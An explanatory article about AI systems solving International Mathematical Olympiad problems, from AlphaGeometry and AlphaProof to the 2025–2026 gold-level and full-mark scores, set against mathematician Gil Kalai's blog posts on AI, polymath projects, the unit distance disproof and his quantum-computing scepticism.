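# Gil Kalai on AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad

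## Gil Kalai and the olympiad results

Gil Kalai is an Israeli mathematician whose university page lists his main interests as combinatorics, the study of discrete objects such as graphs and finite sets, and convexity. He earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1983 and joined its faculty two years later. Since 2018 he has been professor emeritus there and a professor of computer science at what is now Reichman University in Herzliya. In *Interview with Gil Kalai*, Mansour (2022) lists among Kalai's breakthroughs the disproof, with Jeff Kahn, of Karol Borsuk's 1933 conjecture that every set of diameter 1 in *d*-dimensional space can be split into *d* + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Kahn and Kalai built finite sets that need at least (1 + δ)^√*d* pieces, for some fixed δ > 0, which exceeds *d* + 1 when *d* is large enough.

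Kalai has written the blog *Combinatorics and more* since 2008. He told Mansour that he does so mainly because he likes to write about other people's work. He is also known for arguing, against most experts, that quantum computers cannot work. In 2025 and 2026, several of his posts discussed AI and mathematics. By then AI systems had gone from solving problems in a hand-picked geometry set to earning gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July 2026 they reached full marks.

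### The contest

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an exam for school students that began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who face six problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42. Contestants must write proofs. Guessing the right number is not enough to solve a problem, though an incomplete argument can earn some points.

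Medal cutoffs depend on how each year's contestants did, because medals go to the top half of the field and gold to about 8% of it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The gold share has recently been a little higher. In 2024, 58 of 609 contestants reached the gold cutoff of 29 points, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). In 2025, 67 of 630 won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). AI systems don't receive medals, so a "medal-level score" means one that would have earned a human contestant that medal that year.

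### AlphaGeometry

The first well-known result covered only geometry, one of the four olympiad subjects. In January 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for plane geometry. Hardly any human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so the researchers made their own theorems to use as training data.

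A program first drew nearly a billion random figures, adding one point, line or circle at a time so that every figure was consistent. A deduction engine then worked out everything that followed from each figure. It applied geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" and treated relations among angles, ratios and distances as linear equations. For example, given *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, it finds that *b* = *d*. When the engine ran out of new facts, the program picked a fact and traced it back to the smallest set of premises that yields it. The premises, the fact and the steps between them make up a theorem with its proof. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million of these.

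Many olympiad problems need an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that the problem does not mention and the solver has to add. A deduction engine cannot add one, because it only derives facts about objects already in the figure. But some of the synthetic proofs use points that are not needed to state the conclusion. One proof that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, for example, uses two points, D and E, that are not needed to draw either line. Trinh and colleagues moved such points out of the premises and into the proof, where they served as examples of what a solver would add. About 9 million of the theorems had proofs with auxiliary constructions. The team trained a small language model (a system that learns to predict the next piece of a text) on all 100 million proofs, and then again on those 9 million.

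AlphaGeometry runs the engine first. If the engine runs out of deductions before reaching the goal, the language model adds one construction to the figure, and the engine runs again. For example, to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the model adds D, the midpoint of BC, which gives the engine two triangles with matching sides to compare. Harder problems take more rounds, and the solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 IMO needed three added points.

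AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 IMO problems in its test set, and the best earlier method solved ten. According to the American Mathematical Society, the average human gold medallist would have solved 25.9 and the average silver medallist 22.9. The human figures are approximate because Trinh and colleagues converted partial marks into fractions of a problem (four points out of seven count as 0.57). The test set excluded every problem that AlphaGeometry's input language could not express, including geometric inequalities.

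The deduction engine deserves much of the credit for this result. It solved 14 of the 30 problems without a language model, which beat the previous record. Adding a list of construction tricks written by humans raised the total to 18, and using the trained model's suggestions instead raised it to 25. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model, solved none when it had to write whole proofs. When it supplied constructions for the engine, the total was 15.

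### AlphaProof and the score of July 2024

Six months later Google DeepMind tried a full IMO paper. For geometry it used AlphaGeometry 2, whose input language, as Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, explain, could also express problems about moving objects and linear equations between angles, ratios and distances. In its final form it solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from the previous 25 years, against 54% for the original, Chervonyi and colleagues report. (The original's 25 out of 30 is also about 83%, but of a set that contained only problems it could read.)

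A new system, AlphaProof, attempted the rest of the exam. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) treat proving something in Lean rather like a board game, and AlphaProof's design is based on AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The position is the list of available facts and goals still to be proved. A move is a "tactic", a short command that changes the list, and Lean rejects any invalid move. A neural network takes the position as input, suggests a few promising tactics and estimates how far the proof is from completion. A tree search uses both the suggestions and the estimate to decide which sequences of tactics to explore.

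Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proving, only the longest branch counts. Branches of three and five steps therefore score −5 rather than the total of −8. This scoring gives an advantage to splits into parts of similar difficulty.

The network was first trained as a language model on some 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Most of its skill came from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error and trains on its successful attempts. This requires a very large number of problems, so a version of Gemini, Google's large language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean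 statements. Many of the translations were poor, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or refute a mistranslated statement, and Lean could check the proof in either case.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem, some simpler and some more general, and trains on them until it can solve the original. It solved 33.2% of past IMO problems outside geometry with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with twelve hours. Training on variants, which took 500 chip-days per problem, raised the figure to 58.3%. With that training, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

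At the 2024 contest, specialists translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones before trying to prove the rest. It proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, after training on variants of each for two to three days. One of the three was Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its translation, by adding a point E that made the angle AEB a right angle. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, which were from Kalai's own field.

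The four complete solutions earned 28 points, the top of the silver range and one point short of gold. Google DeepMind announced the score that July but did not publish a full account of the method until November 2025, in *Nature*. Hubert and colleagues wrote there that the IMO had "so far remained out of reach" for large language models working without a formal checker, but two such models had reached gold level four months earlier.

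### Proofs in ordinary language: 2025 and 2026

Those two were an experimental model from OpenAI and Gemini Deep Think from Google DeepMind. Both were general-purpose "reasoning" models, which are large language models trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. They read the problems in natural language, as the contestants did, and wrote their proofs in prose, without using Lean or a geometry engine. GDN Online singled out this use of natural language as what set them apart from earlier systems.

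OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI had former IMO medallists grade its proofs, while Google DeepMind's score was officially certified. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, points out that both models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Five human contestants got full marks that year.

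Without Lean, nothing guarantees that a proof is right, so a person or a system has to read it. NVIDIA's 2026 entry is the best-documented example of a system checking its own proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used three versions of the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model. In the first round, these wrote 384 attempts at each problem, following eight different sets of instructions (one was to look for intermediate results first, another to look for counterexamples). Two of the versions then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the models used the criticism to rewrite the best attempts, for up to eight rounds. The system chose what to submit based on a final 48 judgments of each candidate.

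The system scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff of 29. It solved four of the problems completely and earned a single point on each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6. The cutoff was also 29 in 2024, when 28 points earned silver. The system's own judges had estimated the total at about 32 because they gave credit on Problems 3 and 6 that the official graders did not. Lean would have rejected those proofs. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot, since a separate jury of models made the same grading mistake.

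Others did better at the 2026 IMO. It took place in Shanghai with 666 contestants from 117 teams, record numbers according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants scored 42. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported in July 2026 that two AI systems from Chinese companies also scored 42: Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of a family of three.

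Within weeks, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported full marks of 42 points for each, according to The Standard. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes software that takes the older approach of working in a formal language and sends a model through repeated sessions of solving and reviewing. It also solved formalised versions of all six problems, whether it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI. With GPT-5.6, it solved all 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. AlphaProof's best result was 56.1%, on the part of that collection its makers had set aside for testing.

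*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives some evidence of how much of these results comes from the model and how much from the software around it. It compares five models' scores on the 2026 problems in their own makers' coding agents with their scores in AutoFyn, a program that keeps a model working on a long task over many attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both. GLM 5.2, a weaker model, rose from an average of 20.7 points to 32.0 with no change to the model, enough to move it up a medal. But the software's help was limited. NVIDIA's system had earned one point on Problem 3, and the weaker models failed to solve it in all eighteen of their runs.

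## What Kalai has written about AI and mathematics

Kalai has no known comments on AlphaGeometry or on the medal-level scores of 2024 to 2026. His posts about AI between late 2025 and June 2026 mostly concern research mathematics, where nobody knows the answer in advance. The only olympiad he recalls in them is the Israeli Mathematical Olympiad, where he received a consolation prize. In *Updates and Plans V* (2026), he describes finding a 1971 *Jerusalem Post* article about it, in which the reporter described him as "apparently indifferent yet secretly jubilant".

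### Ten questions for ChatGPT

In late 2025 Kalai published *Ten Recent Questions for ChatGPT*, a list of questions he had asked the chatbot. Some had nothing to do with mathematics. For example, he asked for a nice place to spend a night between Yellowstone and Boise, and (in Hebrew) an explanation of absolute zero for eleven-year-olds. Five came from research projects.

One of these concerned Radon points. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, so three points in the plane give a triangle. Radon's theorem guarantees that any *n* + 2 points in *n*-dimensional space can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. A point that both hulls share is a Radon point. For four points in the plane, either one lies in the triangle formed by the other three, or the four are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. Larger sets can be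 split in more ways and can have a region of Radon points. Kalai asked whether this region is always convex for 2*n* + 2 points.

On a line (*n* = 1), the Radon points form a convex set. If the four points are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right, the segments from *a* to *c* and from *b* to *d* overlap exactly between *b* and *c*. No point to the left of *b* can be a Radon point, because both groups would have to contain *a*, and no point to the right of *c* can be one, because both would have to contain *d*. This is not always true in three dimensions, where Kalai and Joe O'Rourke found by computer eight points whose Radon points do not form a convex set. Kalai presents the counterexample as theirs and doesn't report what ChatGPT had answered, so the example is not evidence either way about the model.

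Kalai reports what ChatGPT did with a question about groups that he first raised on his blog in 2008. A finite group is a finite set with a well-behaved multiplication, such as the six ways of rearranging three objects, and its order is the number of its elements. By one of Sylow's theorems, if *p* is a prime and *p*^*i* divides the order of a group, then the number of subgroups of order *p*^*i* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. By Frobenius's theorem, if *n* divides the order, then the number of solutions of *x*^*n* = 1 is a multiple of *n*.

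For *n* = *p* and *i* = 1, these are the same theorem. Suppose the group has *k* subgroups of order *p*. Any two of them share only the identity, so each contributes *p* − 1 other solutions of *x*^*p* = 1, and there are 1 + *k*(*p* − 1) solutions in all. This number is a multiple of *p* exactly when *k* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. For example, the group of six rearrangements of three objects has three subgroups of order 2 and four solutions of *x*² = 1.

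Kalai asked ChatGPT for a conjecture that generalises Frobenius's theorem and includes Sylow's. ChatGPT proposed several, which he called "bold", and wrote a blog post about them. Kalai was hesitating over whether to publish it. His hesitation is understandable, because a conjecture that fits two known theorems may be easy to write down and very hard to settle, and there is no marking scheme to check it against.

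Kalai also asked ChatGPT to "raise questions and research directions" about the convex hulls of curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations, a topic he had suggested as a collaborative project in 2014. Mathematicians know much less about these than about polytopes, the well-understood convex hulls of finitely many points, such as polygons and cubes. He noticed that the conversations sometimes got "personal". When he mentioned that he had known the mathematician Pachner, who died young, ChatGPT called it "moving to hear a personal memory".

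Around the same time he asked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, for examples of AI in notable mathematical developments. He found several of the answers interesting. (Another of his ten questions to ChatGPT was whether "notable", "noteworthy" or "significant" is the strongest word, which may have been preparation for this.)

Besides asking AI questions, Kalai has professional contact with it through Ron Wettenstein, a doctoral student he supervises at Reichman University with Udi Boker and Alex Nadel. Wettenstein and Nadel have written an algorithm that explains the output of decision trees, which are models that make predictions through a series of simple tests. The algorithm uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a result among its contributors, which in this case are the model's inputs.

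### Early 2026

In January 2026 Kalai's wife showed him a Hebrew news article about progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The article was about Larry Guth and James Maynard, both of whom Kalai knows, but he recognised neither man in the picture, which turned out to be AI-generated. In *A Ten-Year-Old Video about Larry Guth and Netz Katz*, he joked that breakthroughs "are still achieved by real people" but that their photographs are optional. The claim about real people stopped being true about four months later.

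By February, Kalai was reporting an AI result in one of his own subjects, the analysis of Boolean functions. He remarked in *Updates and Plans V* that GPT-5 had recently solved a problem from a 2014 list of open problems in the field. A Boolean function takes a string of yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. An election between two candidates is an example, with votes as the inputs and the winner as the output. The influence of a voter is the probability, when everyone votes at random, that changing that one vote changes the result. Under majority rule with three voters it is 1/2, because a vote matters only when the other two disagree. One of the field's fundamental theorems is named after Kalai, Jeff Kahn and Nati Linial.

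Kalai does not name the problem that GPT-5 solved or say how hard it was, so his remark shows only that a general-purpose model solved a problem that specialists had left open for more than a decade. He gives more detail about a problem that was still open, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture of 2008. It concerns polynomials *f* of degree at most *k* in *n* inputs, each −1 or 1, that take values between −1 and 1. The conjecture is that some input always has influence at least (V(*f*)/*k*)^*C*, where V(*f*) is the variance of *f* and *C* is a constant. If it is true, any such function that has low degree and isn't nearly constant has at least one input with a noticeable influence, however many inputs there are.

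Kalai presented twenty of his favourite problems at a conference in 2013. He estimates that about 30% of them, or around six, saw substantial progress or a full solution in the following twelve years, which gives a sense of the usual pace. He now plans to try AI tools in his own research and describes himself as "cautiously optimistic—perhaps naïve".

### Adding AI to polymath

A polymath project is a public attempt by many mathematicians to solve one problem together, usually in the comments of a blog. Polymath 3 dealt with how many edges you might need to walk along to get from one corner of a polytope to another, a question Kalai has worked on for years. The answer is three for an ordinary cube and *d* for a *d*-dimensional cube. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that the number of edges needed never grows faster than some polynomial in the polytope's dimension and its number of highest-dimensional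 faces.

On 3 April 2026, in the post *Polymath Plus AI*, Kalai, Nissan Hajaj of Google Research and the physicist Ido Kaminer proposed opening such projects to AI agents. The idea came from Hajaj. Kaminer and collaborators developed the Ramanujan Machine, a program that generates conjectures about mathematical constants. The post's candidates for a first problem included a combinatorial version of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

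Each AI agent receives a short statement of the problem, a link to the discussion so far, and a request for a comment of three or four paragraphs. The comment can offer a new idea, respond to somebody else's, or give a proof, a counterexample or a computer program. Hajaj imagines four stages. In the first, people run the page by hand, and every AI participant has to find its own way to post. In the second, agents get a programming interface. In the third, AI helps to write, review and moderate the content, and in the fourth it also gets special tools and resources. The experiment on Kalai's blog would cover only the first two stages. In the long run, Hajaj would like people and agents to maintain something like Wikipedia entries on open problems, with dedicated computing power to look for solutions.

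The first project started on 5 April, according to an update that Kalai, Hajaj and Kaminer added to the post. Unlike an olympiad, where official graders mark the proofs, the polymath pilot relies on the people and agents who read the comments to do the checking. Automated review comes only at the third stage, which is not planned for the blog.

Open comment sections also attract material that few people want to check. In *Polymath News and AI*, Kalai (2026) announced the plan on the Polymath Blog and mentioned that some projects might run there too. The only reply, posted in June, advertised a Lean-certified theorem that had supposedly made the Riemann hypothesis obsolete. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement somebody typed in, but a person has to judge whether that statement has anything to do with the Riemann hypothesis. A project open to every agent could need many such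 judgements.

### "Truly amazing"

Kalai dropped his caution in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane. In *Amazing: Erdős' Unit Distance Problem was Disproved!*, he called the result "truly amazing" and compared it to Appel and Haken's 1976 computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map. He thought it might prove to be a landmark whose importance goes beyond mathematics. The comparison understates the change, because Appel and Haken used a computer to work through the cases of their own argument, while OpenAI's model found the argument itself. Nine mathematicians then wrote a paper explaining it.

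Kalai knew this problem well. From the lectures he attended in November 2025, he had picked out one by Orit Raz on a "mind-boggling program" for lowering the known upper limit on the number of equal distances. The model's result was instead a set of points with more equal distances than Erdős thought possible. This did not make Raz's approach redundant, and Kalai still recommended her work to his readers.

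He then listed other recent successes, jokingly placing one from January 2026 in "ancient times". Ori Gurel-Gurevich, Asaf Nachmias and Sushant Sachdeva had used an internal OpenAI model to settle a problem about electrical flow in graphs. Pablo Soberón had used tools based on language models while brainstorming for a paper about a conjecture Kalai made in 1974.

That conjecture, the cascade conjecture, extends Radon points from two groups to any number. A point belongs to the *r*-th core of a set if one can split the set into *r* groups whose convex hulls all contain the point. A set has as many cores as it has points, though some may be empty. Kalai conjectured that the dimensions of the cores always add up to at least zero, with an empty core counting as −1. For three points on a line, the first core is the whole segment (dimension 1), the second is the middle point (dimension 0) and the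 third is empty, so the total is exactly zero. Kalai called Soberón's paper "truly remarkable" and credited AI only with a part in the brainstorming.

### The quantum sceptic

Kalai is known as a sceptic because of his views on quantum computing. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their joint state cannot be fully described by describing each one separately. Noise easily destroys such states. The standard remedy is error correction, which spreads the information in one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones. It works if errors are rare enough and seldom affect many qubits at once. Kalai doubts that real machines can meet either condition.

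His doubt about the second condition dates from 2006, and he restated it in March 2026 in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Physical Cat States is Twenty Years Old!*. He conjectures that whenever a machine puts two physical qubits into the simplest fully entangled state, noise wipes out both with some probability *t*. This also holds in the standard theory for qubits that interact directly.

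The dispute is about qubits that become entangled through an intermediate qubit. Suppose one operation acts on qubits 1 and 2, another acts on qubits 2 and 3, and each wipes out its pair with probability *t*. In the standard theory, noise hits both qubits 1 and 3 only if both operations fail, which has probability *t*². Kalai puts the error rate of the best superconducting machines at around 0.005. At that rate, *t*² is one in 40,000, but he expects the probability to be near one in 200. If he is right, errors come in large clusters and error correction fails.

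A later argument, which he began with Guy Kindler, does not depend on any unusual kind of noise. It uses noise sensitivity, another idea from the analysis of Boolean functions. In *Computational Complexity and Explanations in Physics* (2025), Kalai describes the output of today's small, noisy quantum machines as a mixture of two parts. An ordinary computer could easily produce one part, and the other is so sensitive to noise that no fixed probability distribution describes it. On this argument, such machines could not outperform ordinary computers or build the high-quality error-correcting codes that larger machines would need.

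Google's 2019 experiment directly challenges this. Kalai recounts on *Combinatorics and more* that Google reported its 53-qubit machine had taken about 200 seconds to perform a computation that would take a leading supercomputer far longer. Kalai has since studied the statistics of the experiment's output with Yosi Rinott, Tomer Shoham and Carsten Voelkmann, and he believes the experiment "may indeed have been flawed".

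The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks Kalai is fighting a losing battle. Kalai published Aaronson's criticism, with his own replies, in *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing* (2026). Aaronson points to a dozen other experiments that found, as Google's did, that accuracy falls as the number of operations grows, just as it would if errors were independent. Kalai answers that this measure mainly estimates how often no error occurred, so it is a poor guide to whether errors cluster. That is a fair reply, but he admits that his team looked less carefully at the other experiments, and that recent demonstrations of error correction seem, "at least superficially", to be in tension with his conjecture. He says an error rate of one in a thousand on complex states would satisfy him.

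Kalai expresses little doubt about AI in his posts. The closest he comes is a remark after a lecture on robotics in November 2025 that it is unclear what role AI will ultimately play in that field. His quantum argument gives him no reason to doubt AI either, because he holds that noisy quantum machines are no more powerful than ordinary computers, and AI systems run on ordinary computers.

Kalai does not compare his responses to Google and OpenAI, but the difference in evidence largely explains why he responded differently. Outsiders need raw data to check Google's experiment, and Kalai has repeatedly asked for more of it, whereas they can check the unit distance result by reading the proof. He believes that the raw data of major experiments should generally be public, yet his post on the unit distance result does not ask OpenAI to disclose which other problems it had tried its model on.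 The proof's correctness does not depend on that information, but nobody can work out how often the model succeeds without it.

Kalai draws only one parallel between quantum computing and AI, which concerns people whose work loses its purpose. In *Three Interviews* (2026), he recalls being asked what quantum researchers should take from his work, whoever turns out to be right. He replied that if he is right, much of their effort will reach a dead end, but the smaller problems they solved will still have been worth solving. He then extended this point to researchers in other fields, including his own, because AI "may be able to replace some of us" one day.

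## What a medal-level score shows

A medal-level score can support three claims: that the proofs are correct, that the system performed like a medallist, and that it can do research mathematics. The evidence for correct proofs was good from the start. The comparison with medallists depends on the conditions the systems worked under, and no contest score could settle whether they can do research.

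### Are the proofs correct?

Lean verified every step of AlphaProof's three solutions from 2024. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers then marked them, along with AlphaGeometry 2's one solution, under the IMO's rules. Gowers has won an IMO gold medal and a Fields Medal, and Myers chaired the committee that chose that year's problems. They gave all four solutions full marks, according to Google DeepMind.

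Some of the proofs were very strange. Wieser (2024) announced the result on the Lean users' forum in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. Floris van Doorn then pointed out that AlphaProof's solution to Problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12. Induction normally proves a statement for the first number and then shows that each case follows from the one before. AlphaProof did the whole proof inside the first case, leaving nothing for the second step. Van Doorn thought a student who wrote this would probably still get full marks.

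A person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation allows the counterexample 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed even though it is false. Such errors are a small risk for olympiad problems, which are a few lines long and which specialists translated by hand in 2024, but a much bigger one for research.

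In 2025 IMO graders marked Google DeepMind's prose proofs and found most of them easy to follow, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). Three former medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs.

The IMO's graders had the advantage of an official marking scheme for each problem. Evan Chen explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025) that the organisers agree these schemes before the exam and set out how many points typical kinds of progress earn. Myers had argued that June (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) that a proper comparison with students needs the same schemes, which the IMO does not publish. The schemes matter most for incomplete solutions, but OpenAI's model submitted five complete ones. Epoch AI, in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), says both companies' models solved five problems from a single submission each "without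 a single logical gap", and considers that reliability the real accomplishment.

### Did the systems perform as medallists do?

The 2024 score of 28 was one point short of gold, so one point for partial progress on either combinatorics problem would have raised it to gold level. In 2025 the models scored 35, exactly the gold cutoff, and losing one point would have dropped them to silver. The two scores differed by one problem, a smaller gap than the change of medal suggests.

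In 2024, the systems worked under very different conditions from the students. AlphaProof needed people to translate the problems and took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants had four and a half hours for each session of three. Within minutes of the announcement, Buzzard asked in Wieser's thread whether you can claim a silver medal if one problem took you three days. He thought the students would have solved far more with that much time. Wieser replied that there were probably other requirements, such as being human and under 20.

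Buzzard was right about the medal, but his objection does not diminish the proofs. He accepted that AlphaProof had done the "hard mode" version of the exam, in which the solver has to find the answer as well as prove it. He wrote that he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds" if people had supplied the answers. Gowers was impressed that the program could find a non-obvious construction, which he called "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

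The 2025 conditions were much closer to those the students faced. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's statement that its model read the official problems and worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind's model also worked within the contest time limit, but the company had given it sample solutions and general hints about IMO problems, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Students also learn from old solutions, but they can't take notes into the exam.

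Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points but said the organisation "cannot validate the methods" behind any company's score, including how much computing power the models used, whether people helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes this in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* and also objects that models often write many solutions and submit the one they judge best. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best of their answers, which would probably raise human scores too.

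Outsiders soon addressed part of Dolinar's caveat. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang reached a gold-level result on the same problems with each of three publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their prompts made the model check and repair its own proofs. The results with Gemini and Grok are better evidence, because GPT-5 came out after the contest and its training data could have included the solutions. So gold-level scores didn't depend on a secret model, but these results don't show how much computing power the original entries used.

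By 2026 the contest had firmer rules for AI entries. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had to submit by a deadline. *Наздогнав людей* (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes Xiaohongshu as saying that the rules banned all human intervention and that its solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading. Xiaohongshu's score of 42 is therefore easier to compare with a student's than Google DeepMind's 28 from 2024 is.

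AlphaGeometry is the hardest system to compare with a medallist because it was never tested on a whole IMO exam. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems, from a set that excluded problems that could not be written in its input language. A contestant is tested on those problems too, and on algebra, combinatorics and number theory. The 2024 exam had only one geometry problem, so a system that could solve only geometry would have scored at most 7 out of 42.

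### The doubts about research

When someone in the 2024 forum thread asked whether AlphaProof could already be tried on research, Buzzard answered no. He wrote that the IMO was "child's play" by comparison, because a research advance can take a person months or years. Every IMO problem can be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques that includes neither calculus nor group theory. In his own part of number theory, mathematicians could not yet even state the interesting conjectures in Lean.

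Others in the thread were more hopeful. Kim Morrison pointed out that researchers often need to know whether a minor statement is true before they build on it, so a system that sometimes answered "yes" would be useful even if nobody could follow its proof. Buzzard himself quoted Gowers's view, from the *New York Times*, that if Google DeepMind could solve some hard IMO problems, "a useful research tool can't be all that far away".

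Buzzard also admitted that no test seemed likely to satisfy him. A system's training data might include the proof of a known theorem, and would probably include the techniques needed for a new contest problem. The remaining option was to test systems on open problems. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so one could hold a competition to prove it, but, in his words, "everyone knows this is ridiculous".

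The gold-level scores of 2025 did not end these doubts. Riehl quotes Buzzard's recollection that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus dismissed a prediction that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy". Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not", though he allowed that some or all of the obstacles might be overcome soon.

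Epoch AI made the narrower argument that the 2025 exam in particular showed little. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that the models solved are rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed is rated 50. AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad that May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so the new models could not have shown a modest improvement.

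The solutions didn't reveal much either. Problem 3, the hardest the models solved, is about functions *f* on the positive whole numbers for which *f*(*a*) always divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*). The obvious first step is to try *a* = *b* = *n*. Then *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*), and since it divides the second term, it must also divide *n*^*n*. Trying prime numbers next leads to most of the rest of the solution. Epoch AI found that the models followed this standard route.

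Problem 1, which asks about covering a triangular array of points with *n* lines, was more unusual. A person can notice that when *n* is at least 4, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same puzzle with *n* − 1 lines, so only the case *n* = 3 needs much work. The models proved the same thing with paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to weak spatial intuition. This is decent evidence that the models could work around a weakness, but not that they could do research.

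### The results of 2026

Problems outside the contest gave better evidence. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. A grid with a carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for every ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1 + ε) once *n* is large enough. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by showing that, for some fixed ε, the bound fails for arbitrarily large *n*. Its training data could not have contained a proof, because none existed.

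The First Proof challenge tests how useful AI is for research-level mathematics, and it gives a rough idea of how often models succeed on questions harder than the IMO's. In June 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the challenge's second batch right. Even a C– is progress from two years earlier, when Buzzard's answer was a flat no.

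Buzzard's point about Lean and his own field stopped holding in September. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that an internal Anthropic model had formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task he had been working on himself. The model translated a 1995 account of the known proof and did not discover a new one. The code ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard had to borrow a machine with 96 cores to compile it because his own ran out of memory.

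OpenAI then released 722 mathematics papers at once in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. In *Reports of my death have been exaggerated*, Hart (2026) thought much of the work was correct, "albeit appallingly written". About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

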